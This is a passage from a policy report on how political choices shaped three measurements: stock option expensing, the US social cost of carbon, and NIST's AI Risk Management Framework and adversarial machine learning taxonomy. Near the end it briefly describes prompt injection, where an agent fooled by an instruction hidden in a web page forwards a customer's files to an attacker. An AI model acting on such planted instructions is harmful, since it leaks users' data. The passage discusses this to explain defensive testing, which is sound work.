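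Very few companies chose to count the expense. Until 2002, according to Ruud, Boeing and the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie were the only major firms that had done so. A company that switched would report lower profits than competitors with identical costs, and Statement 123 did not allow it to switch back.

Nearly all the other companies did publish figures in their footnotes, but they tended to set them too low. *Do Firms Understate Stock Option Based Compensation Expense Disclosed* examined 3,368 sets of annual figures from large, medium-sized and small listed American companies between 1996 and 2001. It recalculated the option values with inputs chosen according to FASB's guidance and compared the results with the published ones. The understatements were larger where the expense was larger and where shareholders had weaker control over managers. The clearest signs were in the assumptions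 about how long employees would hold their options and how much the share price would move, for which outsiders had few reliable benchmarks. *Stock Option Expense, Forward-looking Information, and Implied Volatilities of Traded Options* also found that managers exploited their freedom to choose the share price assumption.

This supports the opponents' worry about reliability but hardly supports their remedy, because the companies were erring towards zero, the figure the old rule put in their income statements.

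### The reversal

The collapse of the energy company Enron in late 2001, and the accounting scandals that followed at other companies, changed the politics. Many people came to believe that large option grants had tempted executives to inflate profits and raise the share price before cashing in. Some companies began voluntarily counting options as an expense to win back investors' trust. Nearly 500 had announced the change by April 2004, and by July an investment bank's list had reached 753, including 120 companies in the S&P 500 share index. Some of these were preparing for a new rule, since FASB had reopened the question in March 2003 and a year later published a draft that would make the expense compulsory.

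The House of Representatives tried again to stop the rule on 20 July 2004, when it passed H.R. 3574 by 312 votes to 111. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3574 Stock Option Accounting Reform Act* (2004) describes a version that would have required companies to expense only the options of the chief executive and the four other best-paid executives, and would have exempted certain small companies. The bill would also have delayed the rule until an economic study was complete.

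The Senate never passed the bill. Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing* (2004) attributed this to a lack of time and to opposition from several senators, above all Richard Shelby, the Republican chairman of the banking committee. FASB (2004) announced the final rule on 16 December, and the SEC's chief accountant called it an "important improvement" the same day (SEC, 2004). The SEC later gave many companies six more months to comply. A bill introduced in 2005 would have suspended the rule for a three-year study, but Shelby promised to oppose it too. One of its former sponsors, Christopher Cox, endorsed the rule while seeking confirmation as the SEC's chairman.

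FASB had more allies than in 1994. The SEC backed it throughout, the auditing firms were on its side, and the International Accounting Standards Board, which writes rules used in many other countries, had made the expense compulsory in February 2004. Ruud pointed out that companies were already calculating fair values for the footnotes of their audited reports, which made it hard to argue that the calculation was impossible. She also thought the rule would probably have little effect on the economy because the information was already public.

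FASB's funding had also changed. It used to depend on sales of its publications and on voluntary contributions, many from accounting firms and companies that had to follow its rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed in response to the scandals, replaced the contributions with a compulsory fee on companies with publicly traded securities. Larger companies pay more, and no company can withhold payment because it dislikes a rule.

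The fee probably made it easier for FASB to resist pressure from companies, but it would not have protected the board in 1994, when the danger was that Congress or the SEC would take over its work. The SEC reviews the fee every year, so the funding is not independent of government. In 2004, Shelby's committee and the SEC's support seem to have mattered more than the fee. A large majority of the House still voted to override FASB.

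### How companies prepared for the expense

The rule covered options that had not yet vested when it took effect, so companies could avoid some of the expense by making options vest early. For example, if an option granted at the end of 2003 was due to vest at the end of 2006, the company would have to charge part of its cost to 2006. If the company made the option vest before the end of 2005 instead, it would never have to charge that part to its profits. FASB's staff had suggested closing this loophole, but in October 2004 the board voted 4 to 3 against doing so.

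*Accelerated Vesting of Employee Stock Options in Anticipation of FAS 123-R* (Choudhary, Rajgopal and Venkatachalam, 2006) identified 355 companies that brought vesting forward between March 2004 and November 2005. The companies made 366 announcements, and in 286 they said they wanted to eliminate the expense. Most of the options were under water, meaning that the share price had fallen below the price the employee would have to pay. Companies were more likely to bring vesting forward if their top five executives held more options, and less likely if pension funds or other large investors owned more of the shares. There was little sign that the companies were mainly trying to raise cash or keep their staff.

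These companies changed their employees' contracts to keep a cost out of the income statement even though a footnote already reported it, so they evidently thought the location mattered. Over the five days around the announcement of such a change, a company's shares fell by 0.98% on average, after adjusting for movements in the market. Lyke and Shorter describe a study which found that the shares of 335 companies that chose to count their options as an expense in 2003 performed about as well as the market. Executives may therefore have feared the expense more than they needed to, although the companies that volunteered perhaps had the least to lose.

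Companies also granted fewer options. In a survey published in July 2005, 75% of senior executives said they had cut grants or were cutting them, and ordinary employees lost the most. The rule was not the only cause, because the value of grants had already fallen by nearly 60% between 2001 and 2004, a period that began with a collapse in technology shares. *Effects of Recognition versus Disclosure on the Structure and Financial Reporting*, a dissertation by Choudhary, provides better evidence because it compared recognition with disclosure. Companies that had to recognise the cost reduced their grants by an amount averaging 9% of their annual profit or loss, whereas disclosure alone had led to no reduction.

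Companies had already been setting the option values in their footnotes too low, and they had more reason to do so once those values reduced reported profit. Choudhary found that after recognition, companies biased three of their assumptions more than before, although their figures for dividends and interest rates became more accurate. The change in expected share-price movements alone was worth 4% of the estimated cost.

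The new rule may still have improved decisions. *The Effect of Recognition versus Disclosure on Investment Efficiency* (Wong, 2015) reports that companies' investment became more efficient after 2005, mainly among heavy users of options. This could be because recognised figures are more reliable, or because inattentive investors notice a number in the income statement that they would miss in a footnote. Given what Choudhary found about the estimates, the second explanation seems more likely.

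## The social cost of carbon under four administrations

The social cost of carbon is an estimate in dollars of the net harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide in a given year. US federal agencies began using it regularly in 2008 to weigh the benefits of regulations against their costs. Presidents could change the estimate by choosing its inputs, much as companies that disliked reporting the cost of stock options could shrink that cost. For a tonne emitted in 2020, official estimates have ranged from about $1 to $340. The inputs changed under the same name until 2025, when the government stopped maintaining a common estimate.

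### From emissions to dollars

The Environmental Protection Agency's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) describes a calculation with four steps. Analysts first project population, income and emissions, in recent versions as far as 2300. They then use a climate model to estimate the resulting temperatures and sea levels. Next, they estimate the damage these would cause, including to health, farming and property, and value it at what the people affected would pay to avoid it. Finally, they discount the damage, converting future dollars into a smaller sum today. They run the calculation twice, the second time with a small pulse of extra carbon dioxide. The difference in discounted damage, divided by the size of the pulse, is the social cost of carbon.

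Damage is the hardest of these to model. The first official estimates averaged results from three economic models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, whose results differed widely. At low levels of warming, FUND's damage estimate was well below the bottom of PAGE's range, partly because FUND included health benefits from milder winters in some regions. All the models also omit some harms, which then count as zero. Even EPA's 2023 estimate omits most damage from extreme weather.

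Discounting needs only a line of arithmetic. If D is the damage, t the number of years until it happens and r the annual discount rate, then

present value = D / (1 + r)^t.

The present value of $100 of damage a century from now is $13.80 at a discount rate of 2% a year, $5.20 at 3% and $0.12 at 7%. Moving from 2% to 7% therefore divides the value of that damage by about 120, even if the assumptions about the climate stay the same. The rate matters more here than in most regulation because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long.

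Economists have two ways of choosing r. The descriptive approach looks at what people actually earn on savings and investments. The prescriptive approach starts from ethics, usually with a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg.

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and ρ measures how much we prefer the present simply because it comes sooner. If g is 2%, η is 1 and ρ is zero, the discount rate is 2%. Raising ρ to 1% raises the rate to 3%, which cuts the $13.80 to $5.20. Ramsey thought it indefensible to favour earlier generations in this way, but many economists prefer to base the rate on market returns.

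Experts who agree about the climate can still produce very different estimates of damages. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, William Nordhaus, who built DICE, found much smaller damages than the British government's Stern Review of 2006. Nordhaus attributed the gap to the discount rate, which was 1.4% in Stern's work and 5.5% in his own. At those rates, $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $25 and 47 cents today, respectively.

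### The official values

In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent back a fuel economy rule because the Department of Transportation had put no value on the carbon dioxide emissions the rule would prevent. The court accepted that estimates varied but said the value "is certainly not zero". Agencies then picked their own figures. One Department of Transportation rule used $2 a tonne for damage within the United States and $33 for damage worldwide, while the Department of Energy used a range of $0 to $20.

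In 2009, the Obama administration set up the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon to produce common values. The group's *Technical Support Document* (2010) recommended four values for emissions in 2010, in 2007 dollars: $5, $21 and $35 a tonne, at discount rates of 5%, 3% and 2.5%, and $65 a tonne to represent unusually bad outcomes. The central value was $21.

The table lists the main values for a tonne emitted in 2020. All are in 2020 dollars except the 2017 figures, which are in dollars from a slightly earlier year. The difference is small after rounding. The last column applies each value to a rule that avoids one million tonnes of emissions in 2020.

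| In use from | Damage counted | Discount rate | Per tonne | One million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (Obama) | Worldwide | 3% | $32 | $32 million |
| 2013 (Obama) | Worldwide | 3% | $51 | $51 million |
| 2017 (Trump) | United States | 3% | $7 | $7 million |
| 2017 (Trump) | United States | 7% | about $1 | about $1 million |
| 2021 (Biden) | Worldwide | 3% | $51 | $51 million |
| 2023 (Biden, EPA only) | Worldwide | 2% | $190 | $190 million |
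| 2025 (Trump) | United States, if any | none set | no common value | no common value |

The $51 figure also appears as $46 in 2011 dollars (on EPA's archived *Climate Change* page) and as $50 in 2018 dollars, because of inflation and small corrections.

If the rule cost $40 million and had no other benefits, it would have failed a cost-benefit test in 2010, passed in 2013, failed in 2017 and passed in 2021 and 2023. Real decisions involved more than this comparison, because most rules bring other benefits, such as fuel savings, and the working group told agencies to consider all four of its values. For 2020 emissions, those values eventually ranged from $14 to $152, so the rule would have failed on the lowest value even when it passed on the central one.

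### Which changes came from science

The increase in 2013 came from changes to the models alone. The developers of DICE, PAGE and FUND had published new versions, and the working group ran them with the same discount rates and assumptions about population, emissions and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide as before. The central value for 2020 rose by nearly 60%.

The fall in 2017 came from a change in policy, not from new science. In March 2017 President Trump issued Executive Order 13783, which disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. The order directed agencies to follow Circular A-4, general guidance on regulatory analysis that the White House budget office had issued in 2003. The circular calls for a focus on effects on American citizens and residents, and for discount rates of 3% and 7%.

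EPA recalculated the values with the same three models. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compares the values before and after the change at the same 3% discount rate. The value for 2020 fell from $50 to $7, so leaving out damage abroad removed 86% of it. The higher discount rate lowered the values further. According to the Office of Senator Whitehouse (2020), a Democratic critic of the change, EPA's analysis for repealing an Obama-era power plant rule used values as low as $1.

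President Biden reversed both choices, again without new science. On his first day in office he issued Executive Order 13990, which revived the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases and gave it 30 days to publish interim values. The group's *Technical Support Document* (2021) restored the old estimates, adjusted only for inflation. The group explained why it counted damage worldwide, but the president had already ordered it to do so. By this report's definition, the changes of 2017 and 2021 were both political revisions.

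EPA's 2023 estimate of $190 a tonne depended on both scientific evidence and the choice of discount rate. In *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of the two in a new model, which EPA used as one of its three sources on damage. They started with DICE, which gave $44 a tonne. New climate and population projections and a 3% discount rate tied to economic growth raised this to $59. Newer research on damage raised it to $80, and cutting the discount rate to 2% raised it to $185. About three-quarters of the dollar increase came from the last step, although the share depends somewhat on the order of the steps, because a lower rate magnifies whatever damage is already in the model.

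That last step was partly empirical. Real interest rates had fallen over several decades, so anyone who used the market as a guide in 2010 had reason to choose a lower rate by 2023. Using the market at all was still a choice, as was which market return to use. The 2010 group took a mainly descriptive approach but was "keenly aware of the deeply normative dimensions" of the debate.

### Whether the choices were defensible

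An elected government can reasonably say that its regulations should serve its own citizens. Americans pay most of the cost of an American rule and may not want to pay for benefits that go mostly to people abroad. The 2010 group acknowledged that its worldwide measure departed from past practice, and thought the law generally allowed either approach. It also calculated that the American share of the damage was between 7% and 23%. The 2017 value was 14% of the worldwide one, which is within that range, so it was a plausible figure for domestic damage.

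Counting only damage inside U.S. borders misses some of the harm to Americans. EPA points to the 2011 floods in Thailand, which cost the American company Western Digital $199 million and interrupted car production in the United States. The models did not properly capture such effects, or those of migration and political instability. EPA also notes that regulators count the full cost of complying with a rule, including the part that foreign owners of American factories bear. That makes it hard to justify leaving out the benefits to foreigners.

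The United States also has a selfish reason to use the worldwide figure. It produces about 12% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. If every country counted only the damage its emissions did at home, no country's analysis would include the harm to Americans from the other 88%. Counting damage worldwide may encourage other governments to do the same. Matthew Kotchen, an economist whom EPA cites, estimated that the value in America's own interest was nearly 75% of the worldwide one. That estimate depends on how other countries respond, which is much less certain than where a flood happens. In 2016 another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, upheld the Energy Department's use of a worldwide value in an efficiency standard because saving energy at home has effects abroad.

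The case for a 7% discount rate is weaker. The circular recommends it for rules that displace private investment, since 7% is roughly what that investment would have earned. But the models express climate damage as lost consumption, for which the circular's rate is 3%. The circular also suggests testing a lower rate when a rule has important effects on later generations.

Critics said that the first Trump administration had chosen its inputs to get the result it wanted. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Lowered Cost of Climate Change, GAO Finds* quotes Revesz, a law professor who later ran the White House's regulatory office under Biden, accusing the administration of "ignoring science and economics in its policy decisions". The best evidence for the critics' charge is that EPA kept models that expert advisers had just said needed replacing, even though the administration's order called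 for the best available science. The two inputs EPA did change both lowered the result. EPA also published the higher costs produced by worldwide values and a 2.5% rate, but only as supplementary tests, not as its main estimate.

Both of the Biden administration's main choices raised the value, so the direction of a change does little to show whether it was political. In his January 2025 order, Trump criticized the calculation for "politicization." That fairly describes how Biden's order settled whether to count damage abroad, but it is less convincing as a criticism of the 2023 models, which EPA had opened to public comment and outside review.

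### What the National Academies could settle

The working group had requested the expert advice from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Their report, *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), proposed a separate module for each of the four steps in the calculation, so that specialists could update each one and outsiders could see the inputs and uncertainties. It also suggested new estimates about every five years.

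This process could constrain much of the calculation. The committee asked for probabilities on future population and growth, a climate model that matched current science, and transparent damage estimates. Some of this mattered less than the politics might suggest. When Rennert and colleagues replaced their damage estimates with two alternatives, the result changed by between -18% and +11%, whereas lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% raised it from $80 to $308.

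The committee could also narrow the choice of discount rate. It recommended linking the rate to economic growth, allowing for uncertainty about future rates, and starting from the interest that ordinary savers receive. A government that accepted this advice would have had trouble defending a 7% rate. But the committee could not show that savers' behaviour is the right guide to what people owe to those born a century later.

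It also could not decide whether harm to foreigners should count. It could only say what a sound domestic estimate would require, including how events in other countries affect Americans. Existing models could not produce such an estimate. An administration that wanted a domestic figure could have paid for a better model, which would have been a good answer to the charge that it was choosing the result.

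The order disbanding the working group came two months after the committee's report. GAO found in 2020 that no federal agency was responsible for acting on the recommendations. It advised the budget office to name one, and the office did not comment.

EPA took up the advice under Biden. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper, who had co-chaired the committee, wrote that the agency had "successfully incorporated all of the short-term recommendations". Her endorsement carries weight on the technical questions, but the circle of experts was small, and three of Rennert's co-authors worked at EPA. The working group was supposed to publish final values by January 2022 but was still working on them when EPA released its own in November 2023.

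### The instructions of 2025

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump issued Executive Order 14154, which disbanded the group again and told EPA to consider removing the social cost of carbon from federal decisions. On 5 May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued detailed instructions in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, 2025). Agencies were to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly required it, and then as little as the statute allowed. They were to look only at effects within the United States unless the law demanded more. Even if a court required them to count the tonnes emitted, they were not to put a dollar value on them. Clark expected the occasions for assigning a dollar value to be "few to none". Two months later, the White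 House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to climate change from the AI RMF too.

For the rare exceptions, the order required estimates consistent with the 2003 edition of Circular A-4. This choice avoided the budget office's 2023 revision, which let analysts count effects abroad in some circumstances.

Clark's main reason was uncertainty. He argued that comparing highly uncertain dollar figures with firmer costs and benefits misleads the public, and he listed the difficulties of predicting growth, population and technology so far ahead. The 2010 group had called its own estimates provisional for much the same reasons. It is hard to have confidence in a value that makes the same $40 million rule fail, pass, fail and pass again, although two of those reversals came from presidential orders.

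Uncertainty is still a poor reason to leave the figure out. Rennert and colleagues estimate a 90% range of $44 to $413 at a 2% discount rate, and $12 to $197 at 3%. Both ranges are wide, but neither includes zero. FASB had made the same point about stock options. Under Clark's instructions, an agency might report that a rule avoids a million tonnes, but it would have no dollar benefit to compare with the $40 million cost, and readers could easily treat the missing benefit as zero.

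The first uncertainty on Clark's list was whether, and how much, human emissions are changing the climate. This is a factual question, and an election gives a government no special authority to answer it. The government's own climate research programme had concluded in 2018, during Trump's first term, that greenhouse gases were driving climate change.

Clark wrote that he knew of no Supreme Court decision requiring agencies to count emissions or give them a dollar value, but the Ninth Circuit had faulted an agency in 2008 for failing to do so. For such cases, he told agencies to ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", which means declining to follow an appeals court's reading of the law in other disputes. Congress could settle the matter by writing a discount rate and a geographical scope into law, but its members disagree. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of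 Greenhouse Gases* (2025) reports that some members question whether the method follows federal guidance, while others think the estimates are outdated and too low.

By 2026 the dispute had moved from the value of avoided emissions to whether EPA would regulate emissions at all. Law360's *Top Enviro Policy Developments From The First Half Of 2026* (2026) lists the repeal of a key rule underlying federal climate regulation. According to Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation*, a further repeal laid the legal groundwork for EPA to abandon such regulation completely, though it was unclear whether the courts would agree. In August, Chemnick's *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback* (2026) reported that a pending case might be delaying the administration's next major rollback.

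When the federal government withdraws its estimates, states and other countries can still use them. GAO found in 2020 that several states, including New York and California, were using values taken largely from the working group's earlier estimates, which the federal government had withdrawn. Canada adopted EPA's new values for its own federal departments in April 2023, while EPA was still revising its draft.

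## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework: ordered deletions and a change of name

On 23 July 2025, two months after Clark told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on carbon emissions, the White House published an AI Action Plan that told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from the AI RMF. Fourteen months later, President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The deletions could weaken some tests, though fewer than the list of deleted subjects suggests. The new name has mostly made federal documents harder to find and to match with documents written by others.

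### The order to delete

The White House put the instruction in the plan's section on free speech and American values. It reasoned that people would increasingly learn, work and follow the news through AI, so government policy should not steer these systems away from free expression. It also wanted the models that agencies buy to be truthful and free of social agendas. Trump signed an order setting terms for those models' political neutrality the same day the plan was released.

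The free-speech argument is strongest for misinformation. When a government agency lists false content as a risk, and laws or contracts reward companies for managing the listed risks, a cautious company may start filtering things people are entitled to say, even though the list is voluntary.

On DEI, the administration complains that developers who pursue equal results between groups will make their models less accurate. This can happen, but it concerns what developers do with a test result and gives no reason to avoid running the test. The argument doesn't work at all for climate change, since measuring a company's electricity use doesn't threaten anyone's speech.

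Critics of the plan replied that the deletions would discourage companies from looking for discrimination. They also thought a government itself interferes with expression when it orders words removed from a technical document. The first objection depends on what the framework recommends that companies do.

### A revision in progress

In August 2026, more than a year after the order, NIST still had version 1.0 on its website, under a notice that "a revised version is in progress". In the notice, NIST attributed the change to the White House and repeated its instruction in one sentence, but gave no reason of its own.

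NIST had said in 2023 that it would update the framework in response to new technology, standards elsewhere in the world and users' experience. None of these prompted the order, so a revision that carries it out would be political, even if NIST also makes useful technical improvements.

The delay is hard to interpret. NIST could delete a few words quickly, so it may be rewriting much more than the White House asked for, or it may be in no hurry. The original took 18 months to draft, and a full revision with public comment could easily take as long.

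NIST has acted on other parts of the same plan. In May 2026 it held a workshop on handling AI incidents, meaning attacks on AI systems and harm caused by their misuse or malfunction. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the resulting report in November. NIST's next steps include updating its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents. The White House can therefore add topics to NIST's work as well as remove them, and in this case the addition progressed faster.

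### Where the words occur

Few of the banned words appear in the framework. NIST (2023) never uses "misinformation" or "climate" in the executive summary, the chapter on trustworthy AI or the introduction to the four functions. "Equity" and "diversity" occur once each in those passages. None of the 72 subcategories mentions misinformation or climate change.

DEI is easier to find because it is the subject of GOVERN 3, a heading about a company's workforce, and diversity comes up again in two of the subcategories. Misinformation appears in the Generative AI Profile, in the definition of information integrity, one of the Profile's twelve risks. The White House named only the AI RMF in its order, so NIST has to decide whether the Profile counts as part of the framework.

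The table sets out the passages most closely connected with the three subjects.

| Passage | What it asks for | Effect of deleting only the words |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3 and 3.1 | Priority for DEI in the workforce, and a diverse team to make decisions about risk | Most of the text goes, but it contains no test of a model |
| MAP 1.2 | A varied group of people, including demographically, to describe how a system will be used | The demographic part goes |
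| MEASURE 2.11 | Evaluation of fairness and bias | None |
| MEASURE 2.12 | Assessment of the environmental impact and sustainability of training and running models | None |
| Profile: information integrity | Attention to content that blurs fact and fiction, or that could feed large disinformation campaigns | "Misinformation" goes, and "disinformation" could stay |

An editor who read the White House's order literally could therefore comply without changing any Measure item. One who tried to remove the subjects as well as the words might delete MEASURE 2.11 and 2.12, along with the Profile's suggested actions for them. The first reading fits the text better, because the order calls for removing references, though the politics behind it may favour the second.

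GOVERN 3 could still influence testing indirectly. MEASURE 2.11 covers the fairness problems that a company identified at the Map stage, so who takes part in that stage can affect what gets tested. NIST argued that a diverse team shares ideas more openly, which helps it notice problems and new risks. This is plausible, particularly for harms that fall on people unlike the developers. But NIST gave no figures in the framework to support it, and a company can also find such problems by consulting the people affected.

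### Deleting a word and deleting a test

Suppose a hiring tool recommends 50 of every 100 men who apply for a job and 35 of every 100 women. A common measure, the impact ratio, divides the lower selection rate by the higher one:

impact ratio = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

A company can calculate this whether or not the framework contains the word "equity". A sentence in the chapter on trustworthy AI says that fairness involves "equality and equity" and that companies should address harmful bias and discrimination. That sentence would still support the calculation if "and equity" were deleted.

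A change to the definition of bias would do more damage. NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias. Computational and statistical bias often comes from samples that don't represent the population. Human-cognitive bias comes from how people interpret a system's output. Systemic bias lies in the data, in an organisation's practices and in the wider society. NIST says all three can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate.

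In the hiring example, the training data might contain so few women that the tool assesses them inaccurately. The company would find this by comparing the tool's error rates for men and women, and could fix it with more data. But the data might be a complete and accurate record of twenty years in which managers passed over good female candidates. The tool would then predict the managers' decisions equally well for both sexes, and the company would find nothing wrong by comparing error rates. Only someone looking for systemic bias would have a reason to question the record.

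If NIST dropped the category of systemic bias because the term sounds like DEI, companies could check for fewer kinds of bias even if the wording of MEASURE 2.11 stayed the same. Outsiders would find this harder to spot than the deletion of a numbered item.

For MEASURE 2.12, the Profile suggests that companies measure or estimate the energy and water they use to train, adjust and run their models. They could still do this without mentioning climate change, and many would want to because they pay for the electricity. Another suggested action, checking whether carbon offset programmes work, would make little sense without reference to climate change. A company would then have a figure for its energy use but no account of the harm that use causes.

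Information integrity has the weakest protection because no Measure item is devoted to it. NIST attached it to suggested actions scattered through the Profile, many of them about tracing where content came from. These actions could survive under another label, and so could tests of whether a model makes things up, because the Profile lists confabulation as a separate risk.

Tests that only make sense if misleading the public is a harm are the most likely to disappear. An example is asking a model for a hundred false news stories about an election and measuring how many readers believe them. The Profile uses "misinformation" for falsehoods that people spread without meaning to deceive and "disinformation" for deliberate ones. If NIST deleted only the references to misinformation, developers would still have good reason to run that test, because the stories are deliberately false. NIST would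 have to go beyond the order's wording to remove that reason.

### What the states would inherit

Two states have written NIST's documents into their AI laws as a defence, and both chose the latest version over a fixed one.

In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205, which covers AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those about jobs, loans or housing. If the state's attorney general brings a case, a company can defend itself by showing that it found and corrected the violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. Texas's House Bill 149, from 2025, has a similar defence but names the Generative AI Profile rather than the AI RMF.

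| | Colorado, SB 24-205 | Texas, HB 149 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST document | AI RMF, alongside ISO/IEC 42001 | Generative AI Profile |
| Version | Latest | Most recent |
| Alternative | Another recognised framework, if roughly as strict as the act or stricter | Another recognised framework |
| Discrimination covered | Unlawful unequal treatment or impact | Intentional discrimination only |
| Status | Start postponed from February to 30 June 2026, with a replacement under discussion | In force since 1 January 2026 |

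The Colorado defence may no longer exist, because legislators postponed the act and kept working on a replacement. The federal government has also been hostile to the act. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to combat state AI laws (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as a rule that might force models to give false results.

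Under the Colorado act as passed in 2024, a company that relies on a framework the act doesn't name has to show that the framework is about as strict as the act itself. The legislature set no such condition for the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, presumably because it trusted NIST and ISO. If NIST published a version of the AI RMF with no fairness item, a company could follow it and still qualify, even if the legislature never voted on the change.

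The practical loss would be limited, because the act itself requires companies that use high-risk systems to assess whether those systems create a foreseeable risk of discrimination. Removing MEASURE 2.11 would make the defence easier to claim, but companies would still have to carry out that assessment.

In Texas, the effect depends on whether NIST applies the deletions to the Profile, which is the document that matters there, or only to the AI RMF. If it revises both, Texas companies would lose more of their reason to test for bias than Colorado companies would, because Texas law gives them so little reason of its own. Under that law, unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent to discriminate. The Profile's suggestions under MEASURE 2.11, which include comparing results between groups, therefore go further than Texas law requires.

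Both legislatures could have avoided this by naming the 2023 and 2024 editions, but that would have tied companies to ageing documents. A state could also accept the latest version only if it still covers listed subjects. Colorado already applies a similar condition to frameworks that its act doesn't name.

### Testing that other laws require

Discrimination law gives many companies a reason to test for bias regardless of what NIST writes. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a selection method that disadvantages one group and isn't justified by the needs of the job, even if nobody intended it. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, and the hiring tool above scored 0.70. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give cases of unintentional discrimination low priority. But Congress wrote this form of liability into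 the statute in 1991, and rejected applicants can still sue.

New York City goes further and requires the measurement itself. Before an employer uses an automated tool to screen candidates, an independent auditor must have calculated impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. In California, employment regulations that took effect in October 2025 make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, so employers there have a good reason to keep records that MEASURE 2.11 only recommends.

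These rules mostly concern employment and bind whoever makes the decision, so the developer of a general chatbot can usually leave compliance to its customers. No comparable American rule requires testing for misinformation, and little in American law makes developers report energy use, although European law requires makers of general-purpose models to document it. NIST's text therefore matters least for bias in hiring, where the political argument has been loudest, and more for misinformation and energy use.

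### "Super" instead of "artificial"

Trump had disliked the word "artificial" since at least the launch of the Action Plan, when he said the technology was "pure genius". He settled on a replacement in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that he told the assembly "artificial" made AI sound fake, and that his government would encourage super intelligence rather than restrain it. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an online poll of his followers in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". His order cited no other consultation.

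He signed it on 29 September as Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms. Documents already issued by agencies, including regulations, contracts and grants, are exempt. Version 1.0 of the AI RMF can therefore keep its name, but the revised version will presumably need a new one.

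Trump's order takes its definition of SI from the legal definition of AI in 15 U.S.C. § 9401. The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition covers a bank's credit-scoring model as well as the most capable chatbots.

Researchers, however, have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. A federal document about the risks of SI might now concern spam filters, while a senator who wants to ban superintelligence means machines that could escape human control. These uses are so different that context will usually show which one a writer means. But suppliers have very little context when a questionnaire item is only about whether they use super intelligence, and two honest suppliers with the same product could give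 opposite answers.

### The attack taxonomy before and after

On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. The draft is the first good opportunity to see what the order does to a technical document. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026) is numbered SP 2400-102, whereas the previous edition, from March 2025, was AI 100-2. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

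The draft's abstract follows the 2025 edition's almost word for word, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems". The title is the same, because Trump's order doesn't cover the term "machine learning". NIST's keywords for the draft still begin with "artificial intelligence" and include data poisoning, evasion (altering an input slightly so that the system misclassifies it) and privacy breach, which are established types of attack from the earlier edition. There is no sign that anyone dropped an attack to suit the new vocabulary.

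The real change in content concerns agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or an email account. In its announcement, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and has added a separate index for them. The 2025 edition covered agents only briefly.

This addition could well change what people measure. An ordinary chatbot fooled by a hostile instruction hidden in a web page gives a bad answer, which a tester can read and score. An agent fooled the same way might forward a customer's files to the attacker. To detect that, the tester has to give the agent a realistic set of tools and record what it does with them. A named entry for such an attack makes it easier for an auditor to ask whether anyone has run the test, and for two laboratories to compare results.

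NIST says it based the draft on a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research. The November document therefore changes the vocabulary for political reasons and the contents for technical ones, and only the changes to the contents affect the tests. This would be hard to see in a computer comparison of the two editions, because the replacement of "AI" with "SI" would show up on nearly every page. The simplest fix is to change "SI" back to "AI" in the draft before comparing the editions.

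### Searching and matching

NIST created its main topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), nine years before the order and updated it on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump signed it. The page's title and web address now use the new term, but the hidden description of its main picture still refers to "different areas of AI". The announcement of the report on the May workshop also uses the new term throughout, although the workshop took place four months before the order. In a draft on managing technology risk across an organisation, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists super intelligence as a field to manage, alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains.

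People who search for these documents under the old name may miss some of them. The problem is probably modest at NIST, where keywords can link the old and new names, and search engines will come to treat the terms as related. It is a bigger problem for researchers who study government policy by counting words. Federal references to "artificial intelligence" should fall steeply from October 2026, and a careless researcher could mistake that for a loss of interest.

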